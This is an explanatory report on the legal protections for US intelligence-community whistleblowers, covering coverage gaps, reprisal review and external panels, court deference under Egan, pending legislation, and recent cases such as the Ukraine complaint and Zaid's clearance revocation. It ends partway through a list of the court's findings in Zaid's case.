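An inspector general found that the National Security Agency had left the required whistleblower-rights provisions out of its nondisclosure agreements (Wagner, 2026, *NSA's non-disclosure agreements lack whistleblower-rights provisions*). When this was reported in August 2026, the Trump administration was considering a standard nondisclosure agreement for the whole government. The protections still apply when an agreement omits the provisions, but an employee who reads only the agreement could easily conclude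 that it forbids a report the law allows.

### What would remain without PPD-19

A President could revoke PPD-19 without asking Congress. The statutes would still ban reprisals against a whistleblower's job or clearance, and their lists of who can receive a protected disclosure would remain in force. A whistleblower could still appeal a retaliatory clearance decision within the agency and then to the DNI. The 2014 law would also still require the DNI to develop procedures to prevent job reprisals.

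Enforcement of the job ban would be less secure. Section 3234 requires the President to "provide for the enforcement" of the ban, as far as possible in the same way as for other federal employees. PPD-19 supplies much of the detail, including a requirement that an inspector general review each claim. A President who revoked PPD-19 would still have to provide some means of enforcement, but section 3234 does not say what happens if the President fails to do so.

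Some protections would also become doubtful. Section 3234 does not mention psychiatric testing, so an employee whose supervisor ordered it in reprisal would have to argue that it was a disciplinary action or a significant change in working conditions. The clearance statute does not mention members of the armed forces.

Directive 120 repeats both protections, but it is an order from the DNI that a later DNI can rewrite. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still listed it in April 2026, under a note that intelligence community policies were "under review for compliance with Executive direction". The note does not single out the whistleblower rules.

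### Coverage by employment status

A whistleblower's protection depends on who employs them, according to ODNI's *What Are My IC Protections?* Two people in the same office can report the same abuse to the same inspector general and have to rely on different laws.

| Status | Protection against reprisal through the job | Protection against reprisal through the clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian employee of a covered intelligence element | PPD-19 Part A and 50 U.S.C. 3234(b) | PPD-19 Part B and 50 U.S.C. 3341(j) |
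| Employee of a contractor to one of those elements | 50 U.S.C. 3234(c), since January 2018 | 50 U.S.C. 3341(j)(9), since January 2018, and Directive 120 |
| Member of the armed forces | 10 U.S.C. 1034 | PPD-19 Part B, as Directive 120 applies it; the clearance statute does not name them |
| FBI employee | 5 U.S.C. 2303 | PPD-19 Part B and 50 U.S.C. 3341(j) |

**Civilian employees** have the fullest protection, but the ban on retaliatory job actions does not cover all of them. PPD-19 excludes positions that the agency head has already designated as confidential or policymaking, and section 3234 has a similar exclusion. An administration that put more jobs in that category would reduce the number of people the ban protects. The exclusion does not apply to the ban on retaliating through security clearances.

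**Contractors' staff** had to wait longer for protection. The ICWPA let them send complaints to Congress from 1998, but neither PPD-19 nor the 2014 law expressly protected their jobs, so a company could dismiss someone for reporting abuse at the NSA without violating either. The executive branch gave them some protection for their clearances before Congress did. Directive 120, as amended in 2016, defines "employee" for this purpose to include contractors and subcontractors.

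The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections In Brief* (2018) describes how Congress extended whistleblower protection to intelligence contractors' staff. In March 2015, Senator Claire McCaskill introduced a bill to extend an existing law for defense contractors' staff to contractors' staff working for intelligence agencies. In October 2017 she introduced another, which would also have covered job applicants and former employees. Both bills went to the Senate intelligence committee, which took no further action. Congress enacted the protection in January 2018 as section 110 of Public Law 115-118, which mainly renewed the government's surveillance powers.

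The 2018 text protected reports to government officials and the intelligence committees but did not expressly mention reports to the employee's company. An employee who went first to a manager there, as many would, had a weaker claim than one who went straight to the government. In December 2022, Congress extended the protection to reports made to the company's supervisors and its head.

A contractor also can't excuse a reprisal by saying that a government official asked for it, unless the request was a "nondiscretionary directive" that the official had authority to give. If the NSA orders a company to remove someone from a contract and leaves it no choice, the company may have a defense. But the NSA official could still be in violation, because since 2022 the ban has also covered government officials who take or direct reprisals.

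Section 3234 covers only contractors working for the listed intelligence elements, while the clearance statute covers contractors to any federal agency. The staff of an AI company doing classified work for the Energy Department, for example, might have protection under the clearance statute but not under Section 3234.

**Members of the armed forces** are covered by a separate law, even when they work at an intelligence agency. The U.S. Code's *Protected communications; prohibition of retaliatory personnel actions* bars anyone from restricting a service member's lawful communication with an inspector general or any member of Congress, not only those on the intelligence committees. It also bans reprisal against service members for making or preparing such a communication, or because others believe they are preparing one.

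This is a wider choice of recipients than civilians get, but it is less useful to someone reporting classified information. The protection against restriction does not apply to unlawful communications, and the Congressional Research Service noted that the law includes no procedure for passing on classified information safely. A sergeant at the NSA could tell a home-state senator about unclassified waste with little difficulty, but describing a secret program would be much riskier.

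Part A of PPD-19 does not cover members of the armed forces, because its definition of a personnel action leaves them out. The executive branch does apply Part B's protection for clearances to them, because Directive 120 expressly includes them. The Congressional Research Service also wrote that PPD-19 "specifically excludes" members of the armed forces, which is true only of Part A.

**FBI employees** are covered by neither Part A nor section 3234. Their job protection comes from section 2303 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, a separate ban that applies only to the Bureau. In PPD-19, Obama ordered the Attorney General to report within 180 days on how well the rules under that ban were working. FBI employees have the same clearance protection as other federal staff. Section 3234 also does not cover the FBI's contractors, though it leaves in place any rights they have under other laws.

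### What the bans do not cover

None of these laws protects an intelligence employee from retaliation for going to the press. Section 3234 protects disclosures to listed recipients, which do not include journalists. An NSA employee who told a newspaper about wasteful spending on office furniture would have no protection under it, even if the information was unclassified.

Disagreements over policy do not qualify either. According to the Congressional Research Service, these include disputes about strategy, analysis, and priorities for spending or collection, unless the employee has a reasonable concern that something is illegal or unconstitutional. An analyst's complaint that the NSA should watch fewer phones in one country and more in another does not qualify, because it is about priorities. If the analyst reasonably believes that the agency is watching some of those phones illegally, reporting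 it qualifies, even if the analyst also dislikes the policy.

The bans also exempt certain special powers that let the DNI, the CIA Director and other agency heads dismiss staff on national security grounds. Under PPD-19, most of these powers are exempt only if the official personally finds that ordinary procedures would be inconsistent with national security, and promptly tells the inspector general. Under the 2014 law, for most of these powers, the official need only find that the dismissal is "in the interest of the United States", and the agency must notify the intelligence committees within 30 days. The statutory exception applies to both jobs and clearances.

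Finally, an agency may punish a whistleblower for something other than the report. Suppose the NSA analyst reports an illegal program and also takes classified documents home. Under the clearance statute, the agency may revoke the analyst's clearance over the documents if it proves by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that it would have done so without the report. The statute also requires "utmost deference" to the agency's assessment of the threat to national security.

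DeVine says the same standard of proof applies to both job and clearance decisions, but the provision cited covers only clearances. Section 3234 sets no standard, so the standard for job decisions depends on the rules the executive branch uses to enforce the section.

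## How reprisal claims are judged and how often they succeed

Inspectors general and agency heads enforce the ban on reprisal in the intelligence community, and the courts have almost no role. Suppose an NSA analyst reports an illegal surveillance program to the agency's inspector general. Two months later, the NSA suspends the analyst's security clearance, citing an undeclared foreign contact. The analyst believes the report was the real reason.

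### The agency reviews its own decision

The analyst has to start with the NSA's own appeal process. PPD-19 requires every intelligence agency to have a process for appealing a clearance decision that an employee considers a reprisal, and Congress put that appeal into statute in 2014. According to DeVine, the 2014 law also lets employees keep their employment status until the appeal is over. This protection has limited value, because an analyst who cannot see classified material has very little work to do.

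The statute also bars an employee from appealing a suspension that the agency imposes to investigate, as long as it lasts no more than a year. The agency head can extend that period by certifying that a longer suspension is needed to prevent imminent harm to national security. The NSA could therefore keep the analyst away from classified work for a year before the analyst could appeal under the statute. The analyst could complain to the inspector general in the meantime.

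An inspector general who finds a reprisal can only recommend a remedy. Under PPD-19 the agency head must "carefully consider" the recommendation but does not have to accept it. The analyst has a right to a remedy mainly when the NSA's own appeal process finds a reprisal. In that case the clearance statute requires the agency to take corrective action, and the 2014 law allowed back pay and up to $300,000 in damages.

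### What each side has to prove

The Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *External Review Panel Procedures*, issued as Instruction 2020.001, sets out the test for reprisal claims involving jobs and security clearances. The first three questions are the same for both: whether the employee made a protected disclosure, whether the agency took, threatened or withheld an action the law covers, and whether the disclosure was a "contributing factor" in what the agency did.

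A contributing factor need not be the main reason. The procedures tell reviewers to follow practice under the Whistleblower Protection Act as far as they can. Under that Act, an employee can often meet this test by showing that the official knew of the report and acted soon afterward. The analyst has a good chance of meeting it because the suspension came only two months after the report.

The burden then moves to the agency, which must prove that it would have taken the same action without the report. For job cases, where the statute sets no standard, the ICIG's procedures require clear and convincing evidence. For clearance cases, they keep the statute's easier test, a preponderance of the evidence with "utmost deference" to the agency.

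The difference could easily decide the analyst's claim. If the NSA had demoted the analyst over the foreign contact, it would need strong proof that it demotes people for such lapses even when they have not blown the whistle. Because it suspended the clearance instead, it only has to show that it would more likely than not have done the same to someone who had not blown the whistle, and reviewers will mostly defer to its judgment of how dangerous the contact was. An official who knew these rules and wanted to punish a whistleblower would suspend the clearance rather than demote them.

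### The External Review Panel

An employee who loses a reprisal claim inside the agency can ask the ICIG for an External Review Panel of three inspectors general. PPD-19 created the panel, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2019 (50 U.S.C. § 3236).

The analyst must have the agency's decision before going to the panel. Neither the statute nor the ICIG's procedures let an employee skip this step because the agency has taken too long. If the NSA never finished its review, the analyst could not reach the panel, whereas most other civil servants can go to the Merit Systems Protection Board after 120 days.

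| Step | Time allowed | What can go wrong for the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst asks the ICIG for a panel | 60 days from the final written decision | The ICIG may reject a late request |
| The agency's inspector general hands over the file | 30 days from the ICIG's request for it | No deadline makes the ICIG ask promptly |
| The ICIG decides whether to convene a panel | 90 days from a complete record, plus 14 days to give notice | The ICIG may refuse |
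| The panel reviews the claim | 270 days | The panel may uphold the agency |
| The agency head responds | 90 days | The agency head may decline to act |

If every office used all its time and there were no delays between steps, the analyst would wait 494 days, or about 16 months, from the request to the agency head's answer. This doesn't include the time for the agency's own review. PPD-19 gave the panel 180 days. Congress extended this to 270, and the ICIG's procedures use the longer limit even for claims brought under PPD-19.

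The ICIG has discretion to refuse a panel. Under the procedures, the office looks for early signs of a factual or legal mistake big enough to change the result, or for new evidence that the analyst could not have produced earlier. It may also convene a panel in the interests of "fundamental fairness". If it refuses, it closes the case, and the procedures provide no appeal.

A panel that does meet upholds the earlier decision unless it finds one of the same kinds of error, new evidence or a serious injustice. It checks whether the factual findings had "substantial evidence" behind them, meaning evidence that a reasonable person might accept even if others would disagree. The panel may take testimony but can also decide from the file. If the NSA's inspector general never interviewed the official who suspended the clearance, the panel could interview that official but would not have to.

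The rules for choosing panel members protect against bias more than the statute requires. Section 3236 lets the ICIG choose the other two members from a list of eleven inspectors general, excluding the one from the agency whose decision is under review. Under the ICIG's procedures, a computer picks them at random instead. A DNI with a close ally in the ICIG's office therefore could not count on a friendly panel, although a later ICIG could rewrite the procedures. If the ICIG has a conflict of interest, another inspector general handles the case.

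### What happens if the analyst wins

A panel that finds a reprisal can recommend that the agency return the employee, as nearly as practicable, to the position they would have held without it. If the reprisal affected a clearance, the panel can recommend that the agency reconsider the employee's eligibility "consistent with national security". So even if the analyst wins completely, the NSA still makes another decision about the clearance.

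The agency head has 90 days to give the recommendation "full consideration" and tell the panel and the DNI what action, if any, the agency has taken. If the agency head does not reply, the DNI must tell the President. This arrangement works worst for staff in the DNI's own office, because the DNI would receive the recommendation, decide whether to follow it and report any failure to respond.

The analyst cannot then go to court. As DeVine notes, the 2014 law does not permit judicial review of clearance decisions or give employees a right to sue over them. The job statute creates no right to sue either.

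POGO's *Strengthening Protections for Intelligence Community Whistleblowers* argues that this leaves enforcement with the people who allowed the retaliation, and calls the protections "toothless". POGO wants independent adjudicators with the power to grant relief. Liz Hempowicz, its public policy director, had made a similar complaint when Congress extended protection to contractors' staff, telling Government Executive (2018) that the new provisions lacked the enforcement mechanisms needed to prevent retaliation.

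The panels have a little leverage over agency heads. The ICIG must report each year to the intelligence committees on what panels recommended and how agency heads responded, so an agency head who rejects a finding by three inspectors general may have to explain the decision to the people who write the agency's budget. That pressure depends on the committees caring about the case, and it may not get the analyst's clearance back.

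### Why courts leave clearances alone

The main legal obstacle to an outside remedy is the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*. Thomas Egan worked as a laborer at a submarine base in Washington State. The Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking problems, then dismissed him because his job required one. Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, and the Court had to decide whether the Board could examine the Navy's reasons for denying the clearance or only the dismissal that followed.

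The Court held, five to three, that the Board could not examine the Navy's reasons for denying Egan a clearance. The Board could check whether the job needed a clearance, whether the Navy had denied one, and whether the Navy could have moved Egan to a job that did not need one. Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the Court, treated a clearance as a prediction about whether someone might compromise secrets. Officials may refuse it on a doubt they could never prove, and he thought a board without security expertise could not say how much doubt was acceptable. He also noted that nobody has a right to a clearance.

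This argument is sensible for a case like Egan's. Wrongly refusing a clearance harms one person, but if the agency wrongly grants one, it may lose secrets it cannot recover. A judge who reinstated someone over the agency's objection would bear none of that risk.

The argument is weaker when an employee alleges reprisal. The analyst would be asking a court why an official acted two months after a report, and courts routinely judge past motives in discrimination cases. Because nearly every NSA job requires a clearance, suspending one can amount to dismissal. If the analyst later lost the job as well, the agency could cite the missing clearance, and the stricter burden of proof for job cases would do the analyst little good. The three dissenters in *Egan* similarly worried that an agency could remove an employee without any meaningful hearing on the real reason.

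The government's best reply is that motive and risk are hard to separate. To decide whether the foreign contact was a pretext, a judge would have to assess how seriously the NSA should have taken it, and *Egan* left that judgment to the agency. In *Hesse v. Department of State* (2000), the federal appeals court that reviews the Board's decisions applied *Egan* to a whistleblower and held that the Board could not consider whether his clearance was suspended in reprisal.

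In *Rattigan v. Holder* (2012), a discrimination case, another appeals court held that an employee might still sue if colleagues knowingly gave security officials false information, because that claim does not challenge the officials' own judgment. A similar rule for whistleblowers would help an analyst whose supervisor invented the foreign contact, but not one whose supervisor reported a real contact out of spite.

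A remedy could also leave the clearance decision to the agency. A court or board could decide only whether the whistleblower's report had led to the suspension and, if so, award pay and damages without ordering the agency to restore access. Judges would still see some sensitive evidence, but they would not decide who should hold a clearance.

*Egan* does not clearly forbid Congress from setting up something like this. Blackmun wrote that courts are reluctant to intrude on military and security matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". The executive branch could still argue from the opinion's broader remarks about presidential control of secrets that the Constitution gives the President the final word. Congress has not tested that argument, and in 2014 it expressly excluded judicial review.

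### How often claims succeed

The evidence on outcomes is thin. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed six inspectors general in *Whistleblower Protection* (2020): the ICIG and those of the CIA, the NSA and three other defense intelligence agencies. From October 2016 to September 2018, the six offices received 5,794 complaints of all kinds and opened 960 investigations, about one for every six complaints. By August 2019, they had closed 873 of these investigations, with average closing times ranging from 113 to 410 days across the offices. The other 87 had been open for an average of 589 days.

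These figures are good evidence that investigations can be slow, which matters to someone without a clearance. They do not give a success rate for reprisal claims, because they cover complaints of every kind, including those about fraud and misuse of equipment.

The ICIG's office began an internal review of reprisal cases and then shelved it. Kevin Poulsen reported in the Daily Beast in 2018 that the reviewers had looked at 190 cases in six agencies. The agencies had found for the whistleblower in only one, and that case had taken 742 days.

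One in 190 is a terrible record, but it doesn't establish a success rate of half a percent. Some of the cases were still open, so the final number may have been higher. The review was never published, so it is impossible to check how the reviewers chose the cases or how many failed for simple reasons, such as a complaint about something other than a protected disclosure. The figure also predates the 2019 statute on external panels.

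Even if a low success rate were measured reliably, it could have several explanations. Many claims may be weak, since an employee who expects a bad performance review has a reason to file a complaint first. Investigators may also be too ready to believe their own agency. The legal test also lowers the rate, because the claim fails if the NSA persuades a reviewer that it would have suspended the analyst anyway, even though the report contributed to the decision. Some employees with strong cases may never file, either because the agency settles with them or because they expect to lose.

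A low success rate gives an employee some indication of the odds of getting a career back through this process. To judge whether the process is fair, an independent reviewer would have to reread a sample of closed files and count how often investigators missed a reprisal. Figures on why each claim failed would also help. The ICIG's annual report on panels goes to the DNI and the intelligence committees, but section 3236 does not require the office to publish it.

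### Attempts to add a stronger remedy

Contractors' staff are closest to getting one. On May 21, 2026, the Senate passed S. 4631, the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act, without objection (text in the Congressional Record, 2026). The bill would remove the exceptions for intelligence work from two existing laws that protect the staff of defense contractors and of other federal contractors. It would also protect people who refuse an order that would break a law related to a contract.

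The deletion matters because those two laws already let an employee sue the contractor, and ask for a jury, if the agency denies relief or takes more than 210 days. The Senate's bill could therefore give contractor employees at the NSA a right to sue that the NSA's own employees would not have. It would also prevent companies from making staff waive this right or take their claims to private arbitration.

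But S. 4631 does not mention security clearances. If the NSA suspended the clearance of a contractor's employee and the company then let the employee go, the company could say it had no choice. The employee might sue and win nothing, because the agency made the decision that ended the job.

The House has been less willing to include intelligence work. Its version, H.R. 5578, passed and went onto the Senate's calendar on July 21, according to the U.S. Congress' *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (2026). FEDmanager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* reports that this version does not cover intelligence contractors, but the National Whistleblower Center, which supports the legislation, lists them as covered in its summary of both bills.

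House leaders then scheduled the Senate's bill, "as amended", for November 30, as Newsroom America's *House Returns Week of November 30 With Whistleblower, Transplant and Affordability Bills* (2026) reported. The House postponed it that day after a quorum objection, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026). If the House passes an amended bill, the Senate will have to agree to the changes before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Intelligence contractors could be dropped from the bill at that stage.

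Government employees such as the analyst have to rely on the annual intelligence bill for better protection, and the prospects for that got worse in 2026. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, complained that the bill for fiscal year 2027 left out whistleblower protections that the committee had approved in earlier years, in some cases for five years. On May 20 he offered an amendment to restore them. The committee rejected it nine to eight, with every Republican voting against it.

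*Wyden Votes 'No' on Flawed 2027 Intelligence Authorization Act* (2026), a statement from Senator Ron Wyden's office, does not list the missing protections, and neither does his dissent. They may have resembled those in the committee's 2022 bill. According to Whistleblowers International, that bill would have strengthened protection against wrongful loss of a clearance, let employees go directly to Congress, and treated exposing a whistleblower's identity as a form of reprisal. Wyden's 2026 amendment would have changed the 2004 law that contains the clearance protections, so it probably dealt with clearances too.

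The majority gave no public reason for leaving the protections out. The committee's report records the vote without explaining it, and the separate views from Chairman Tom Cotton and four other Republicans discuss other parts of the bill. Wyden did welcome section 306, the proposed deadline for security direction. The deadline would help employees reach Congress, but it would not help those who had already lost a clearance for doing so.

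Another proposal, the Congressional Whistleblower Protection Act, would address reprisal anywhere in the government for reports to Congress. Senator Adam Schiff's office (2025) announced the bill in March 2025 and said it would extend protection to more employees at the FBI and in the intelligence community.

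## Exposure, dismissal and prosecution: harms the protections do not reach

An employee can keep their job and clearance and still suffer for making a complaint. Someone may publish the employee's name, or the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) may ask prosecutors to investigate the employee. The President may dismiss the inspector general who promised to protect the employee. Congress wrote the bans on reprisal to stop managers from punishing staff, so the bans mostly do not cover these harms.

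### Who has to keep a complainant's name secret

According to DeVine, an inspector general may reveal a complainant's identity without consent only if disclosure is unavoidable during an investigation or is made to the Justice Department official who decides whether to prosecute. The first exception matters most in a small compartment. If only six people knew about a program, an investigator's questions may reveal which of them complained. The second presumably exists so that prosecutors can act on the wrongdoing the employee reported, but the words DeVine quotes would also cover an official deciding whether to prosecute the complainant.

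Other people who learn the name have fewer restrictions, or none.

| Who learns the name | What restrains them |
|---|---|
| An inspector general | The duty of secrecy, with its two exceptions |
| An agency, including the DNI's office | The Privacy Act, which has several exceptions, including one for disclosures to Congress |
| A member of Congress | No whistleblower law, and the Constitution protects what members say in debate |
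| A reporter | No whistleblower law |
| The President | No whistleblower law, and courts have read the Privacy Act not to cover the President's immediate office |

A separate law forbids exposing undercover intelligence officers, but it helps a complainant only if they work undercover.

The 2019 Ukraine complaint showed how little the protections help someone whose complaint becomes a national story. President Trump said he deserved to meet his accuser and that the White House was trying to find out who it was. The complainant's lawyers wrote to the acting DNI that they feared for their client's safety and that someone had offered a $50,000 reward for information about the client. A news site published a name that October. Donald Trump Jr. repeated it on Twitter, and in December the President reposted a message containing it. During the impeachment trial, Chief Justice John Roberts refused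 to read a question from Senator Rand Paul that included a name. Paul read the question on the Senate floor a few days later. The lawyers never confirmed that the name was correct.

People who wanted the name made public argued that the President should be able to question his accuser's motives. Motives matter in deciding how far to trust a complaint, but the inspector general and the intelligence committees could examine the complainant's political ties without publishing the name. By the time of the trial, the House also had testimony from officials who had listened to the call, so its case no longer depended on the complainant's word.

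Congress has considered making exposure unlawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower* (2021) lists protection of a whistleblower's identity among the provisions of S. 3905, the Senate's intelligence bill for fiscal year 2021. The Senate committee's 2022 bill would have treated exposure as a form of reprisal. Neither proposal changed the list of forbidden personnel actions in section 3234 of the U.S. Code, which still does not mention exposure. The list does include a significant change in working conditions, and an employee could argue that exposure had caused one. That argument would be strongest for someone who could no longer do secret work because the public knew their name.

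Whether such a law would violate free speech depends on whom it covers. The government can usually require its own officials to keep secrets they learn at work, but a law that also punished reporters would be much harder to defend. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who broadcast a phone call that someone else had recorded illegally, because the host had done nothing illegal to get the recording and the call concerned a public issue. Supporters of a wider ban could answer that a complainant's name adds little to public debate, which is reasonable for most complaints but less so for one that leads to a president's impeachment.

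A law limited to officials would therefore be easier to defend and could deter the first leak. But it would not stop people outside government from repeating the name, or a senator from reading it out on the Senate floor.

### When the President dismisses the inspector general

On April 3, 2020, Trump notified Congress that he was removing Michael Atkinson, the Intelligence Community Inspector General (ICIG) who had found the Ukraine complaint credible. The law required 30 days' notice, but Trump put Atkinson on leave immediately. The next day he told reporters that Atkinson had done a "terrible job" and had taken a fake report to Congress. Atkinson then publicly urged whistleblowers to keep using the authorized channels.

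Trump dismissed about 17 more inspectors general on January 24, 2025, without giving Congress the required notice. One was Robert Storch of the Defense Department, whose office receives complaints from staff at the National Security Agency (NSA). In September 2025 a federal judge found that the dismissals had broken the law but declined to reinstate the officials, partly because the President could give the notice and dismiss them again.

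A complaint does not lapse when an inspector general leaves, but the complainant has to trust the successor. A reprisal claim can take well over a year, long enough for the official who took the complaint to lose the job. The employee who complained about DNI Tulsi Gabbard in 2025 first dealt with an acting ICIG, then with a successor who had recently advised Gabbard.

Dismissals may also affect how inspectors general rule. Atkinson lost his job after he found a complaint against the President credible and told Congress that it existed. An inspector general who wants to avoid being dismissed has a reason to rule that a complaint is not an urgent concern, and the complainant cannot appeal that ruling.

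It is hard to tell whether the dismissals have discouraged people from coming forward. Contacts with the ICIG's hotline more than tripled between fiscal years 2019 and 2024, so Atkinson's removal did not produce a lasting fall. Contacts stayed close to the 2024 rate in the six months to March 2026, and the office handled more cases involving an "urgent concern" in those months than in the same period a year earlier.

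These figures count against the claim that reporting has collapsed. But they include contacts from the public and complaints about ordinary workplace problems, and they don't measure how many people stayed silent. An increase in wrongdoing could also keep the number of complaints up even if fear made people less likely to report. A regular anonymous survey, asking intelligence staff whether they had seen abuse and whether they had reported it, would be better evidence.

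Fear can also affect what people put in a complaint, as it did when the 2025 complainant at first held back the most secret details.

### The criminal referral of April 2026

On April 15, 2026, the DNI's office asked the Justice Department to consider criminal charges over the Ukraine complaint. Gabbard had released records of Atkinson's review two days earlier. According to Fox News, which reviewed the referral, her general counsel wrote of "possible criminal activity" by one or more former intelligence employees. He cited two closed-door sessions Atkinson held with the House intelligence committee in 2019. An intelligence official told Fox News the referral was aimed at Atkinson and the complainant.

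Gabbard's office accused Atkinson of failing to do basic checks and of deliberately exceeding his jurisdiction by treating the President's call as an urgent concern. The main accusation against the complainant concerns contact with Democratic congressional staff before the complaint. The complainant left this contact off the original form, according to the Washington Examiner's *ODNI files criminal referrals for ex-inspector general and whistleblower* (2026). Cohen, Perez and Lyngaas report in *DNI Tulsi Gabbard sends criminal referral over Trump’s 2019 impeachment* that Gabbard did not say which laws anyone had broken and left that to the Justice Department's lawyers.

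The accusations against Atkinson, that he investigated too little and misread a statute, would amount to doing his job badly, which is not normally a crime. The complainant's omission is more serious, because knowingly hiding an important fact from a federal investigator can be a crime. Prosecutors would have to prove that the omission was deliberate and that it mattered to Atkinson's decision.

The deadline for charging a false statement made in 2019 would also have passed in 2024, because most federal crimes must be charged within five years. Prosecutors might try to get around this by alleging a conspiracy that continued into later years, but the published parts of the referral don't describe one.

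Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, called the referral an apparent "retaliatory act for whistleblowing itself" (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner Statement on Gabbard’s Criminal Referral of Lawful Whistleblower*, 2026). He added that Gabbard had promised Congress under oath to guard against such reprisals. Jim Himes, his counterpart in the House, told Cohen and colleagues that the referral would come to nothing but would discourage future whistleblowers. He suspected that discouraging them was its purpose.

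Gabbard's office can reply that agencies must report suspected crimes by their employees, and that making a complaint should not permit anyone to mislead investigators. Both points are correct in general, but they would be more persuasive here if the office had identified a crime, or had sent the referral without a public campaign against the people it concerned.

The Justice Department did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether it had received the referral. The department had announced no investigation or charges by early December 2026.

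### Whether a referral counts as reprisal

A criminal referral is probably not a forbidden personnel action. Section 3234 lists ten kinds of personnel action, from appointments and promotions to "any other significant change in duties, responsibilities, or working conditions", and a request to prosecutors is not among them. The definition also covers only contractors' staff and people in a position at an intelligence agency, which is a serious obstacle for the former employees in this case.

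A current employee would have a somewhat better argument. If the NSA referred an analyst for prosecution and then suspended or transferred the analyst because of the referral, that action would be on the list, and the analyst could challenge it as a reprisal. The agency could answer that it would have done the same to anyone under criminal investigation. If the agency took no action beyond the referral, the analyst would still have to pay a lawyer and might wait months to hear from prosecutors.

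The ICIG's own statute, 50 U.S.C. 3033, contains a broader ban. It forbids any "action constituting a reprisal" for a complaint to the ICIG, unless the employee knew the complaint was false or willfully disregarded whether it was true. A referral could plausibly violate this ban if its real purpose was punishment. The published record of the call confirmed the complaint's central allegations, so Gabbard's office would struggle to use the exception for false complaints. But the statute gives the complainant no way to sue, and a reprisal complaint would go to an inspector general whose recommendations the DNI could reject.

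Atkinson fits these protections even less well. He received the complaint, and Congress probably did not have his position in mind when it banned reprisal for making one.

### What happens to someone who gives up on the channels

An employee who takes secrets to a newspaper can go to prison under the Espionage Act of 1917, which covers much more than spying. Section 793 of title 18 makes it a crime to willfully give national defense information to someone who is not entitled to receive it. Section 798 covers classified information about communications intelligence, which is most of what the NSA produces. Each offense carries up to ten years in prison.

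Under the Espionage Act, prosecutors do not have to prove that the defendant wanted to harm the United States. For some charges they have to show that the defendant had reason to believe the information could cause harm, but that can be true of someone who leaked it to expose a crime. The Act has no public interest defense, and courts have usually stopped defendants from telling juries about their good motives. A jury might therefore convict an NSA analyst without hearing that the program the analyst exposed was illegal.

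Trying the official channels first does not protect an employee from prosecution either. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, raised concerns inside the agency about waste and illegal surveillance, and helped with an audit by the Defense Department's inspector general. He later gave information to a reporter at the *Baltimore Sun*. In 2010 prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act with keeping classified documents. They dropped those charges the next year, and he pleaded guilty to misusing a government computer, a misdemeanor. He avoided prison, but by then he had lost his career and spent years defending himself.

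Edward Snowden cited Drake's treatment as one reason for going to the press. In 2013, while working for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton at an NSA site in Hawaii, he gave journalists a large collection of secret documents. The documents showed, among other things, that the NSA was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. Prosecutors charged him with theft and two offenses under the espionage laws. He went to Russia and has not stood trial.

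Snowden told the European Parliament in 2014 that he had raised his concerns with more than ten officials, and that US whistleblower laws did not protect him because he worked for a private company. President Obama had already argued that Snowden had other options, pointing to his 2012 order, Presidential Policy Directive 19 (PPD-19). The NSA said it had found only one relevant email from Snowden, a question about which kinds of legal authority outrank others. In 2016 the House intelligence committee reported finding no evidence that he had tried to raise concerns with any oversight official.

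Snowden was largely right about reprisal. PPD-19 did not protect the jobs of contractors' staff, so Obama's reply did not answer Snowden's concern. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Whistleblowing Statutory Protections* labels the ban on reprisal against contractors' staff as new in 2018, five years after Snowden left. An older law protected defense contractors' staff who reported certain kinds of wrongdoing, including violations of law related to a contract, but it was unclear whether this covered a complaint about surveillance.

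Edward Snowden had a lawful way to report, so he was wrong if he meant that he had none. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 let contractors' staff take urgent concerns to an inspector general and then to Congress. Booz Allen might have dismissed him for reporting this way, but dismissal is a much smaller risk than prosecution under the Espionage Act.

It is less clear that the channel would have worked. A secret court had approved the phone records program, and the intelligence committees knew about it. An inspector general could easily have concluded that Snowden was objecting to a lawful policy. Yet in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorized the program. The channels work best when an abuse is hidden from the people who receive complaints, but here an employee would have had to persuade officials that a program they had already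 accepted was illegal.

That argument does not justify everything Snowden took. The House committee concluded that most of the documents had nothing to do with individual privacy, and he would not have needed those to complain about the phone program. Someone in his position today would be protected for reporting the program to an inspector general or a manager at the contractor, but still not for giving the documents to a journalist.

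### Finding a lawyer who may hear the secret

Disclosing classified information to the wrong person can be a crime, so an employee would be wise to speak to a lawyer first. But the lawyer is not allowed to hear classified details without a clearance and the agency's permission. A lawyer who has neither can still explain the procedure and the rules on reprisal, as long as the client leaves those details out. An inspector general's staff can hear them, but they work for the government and may have to rule on the complaint.

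This gives the government some control over who can properly represent a whistleblower. In March 2025, Gabbard announced she had revoked the clearance of Mark Zaid, who had represented the Ukraine complainant. Trump then ordered every agency to revoke the clearances of Zaid and 14 other people (Cappelletti, 2025, *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney*). Zaid had held a clearance for more than two decades. After he lost it, the government denied him access to a whistleblower complaint he had helped a client file.

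Zaid sued in May 2025. In *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), Judge Amir Ali of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the order against him while the case continued. The government argued that courts could not hear the case because the Supreme Court's decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* left clearances to the executive branch. Ali agreed that a judge may not second-guess an agency's assessment of whether someone can be trusted with secrets, but no agency had assessed Zaid. Zaid claimed that the government had denied him the usual process because of whom he represented, and earlier appeals court rulings allowed judges to review how the government makes clearance decisions.

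Ali found that Zaid would probably win on three grounds:

- **Free speech:** Zaid's work for whistleblowers and other clients opposed to the government was the only reason for the revocation. The government suggested that it was protecting classified information, but the President's order did not mention national security.
- **Due process:** The government had damaged Zaid's ability to practice his profession and had publicly accused him of abusing public trust, without giving him a chance to respond.
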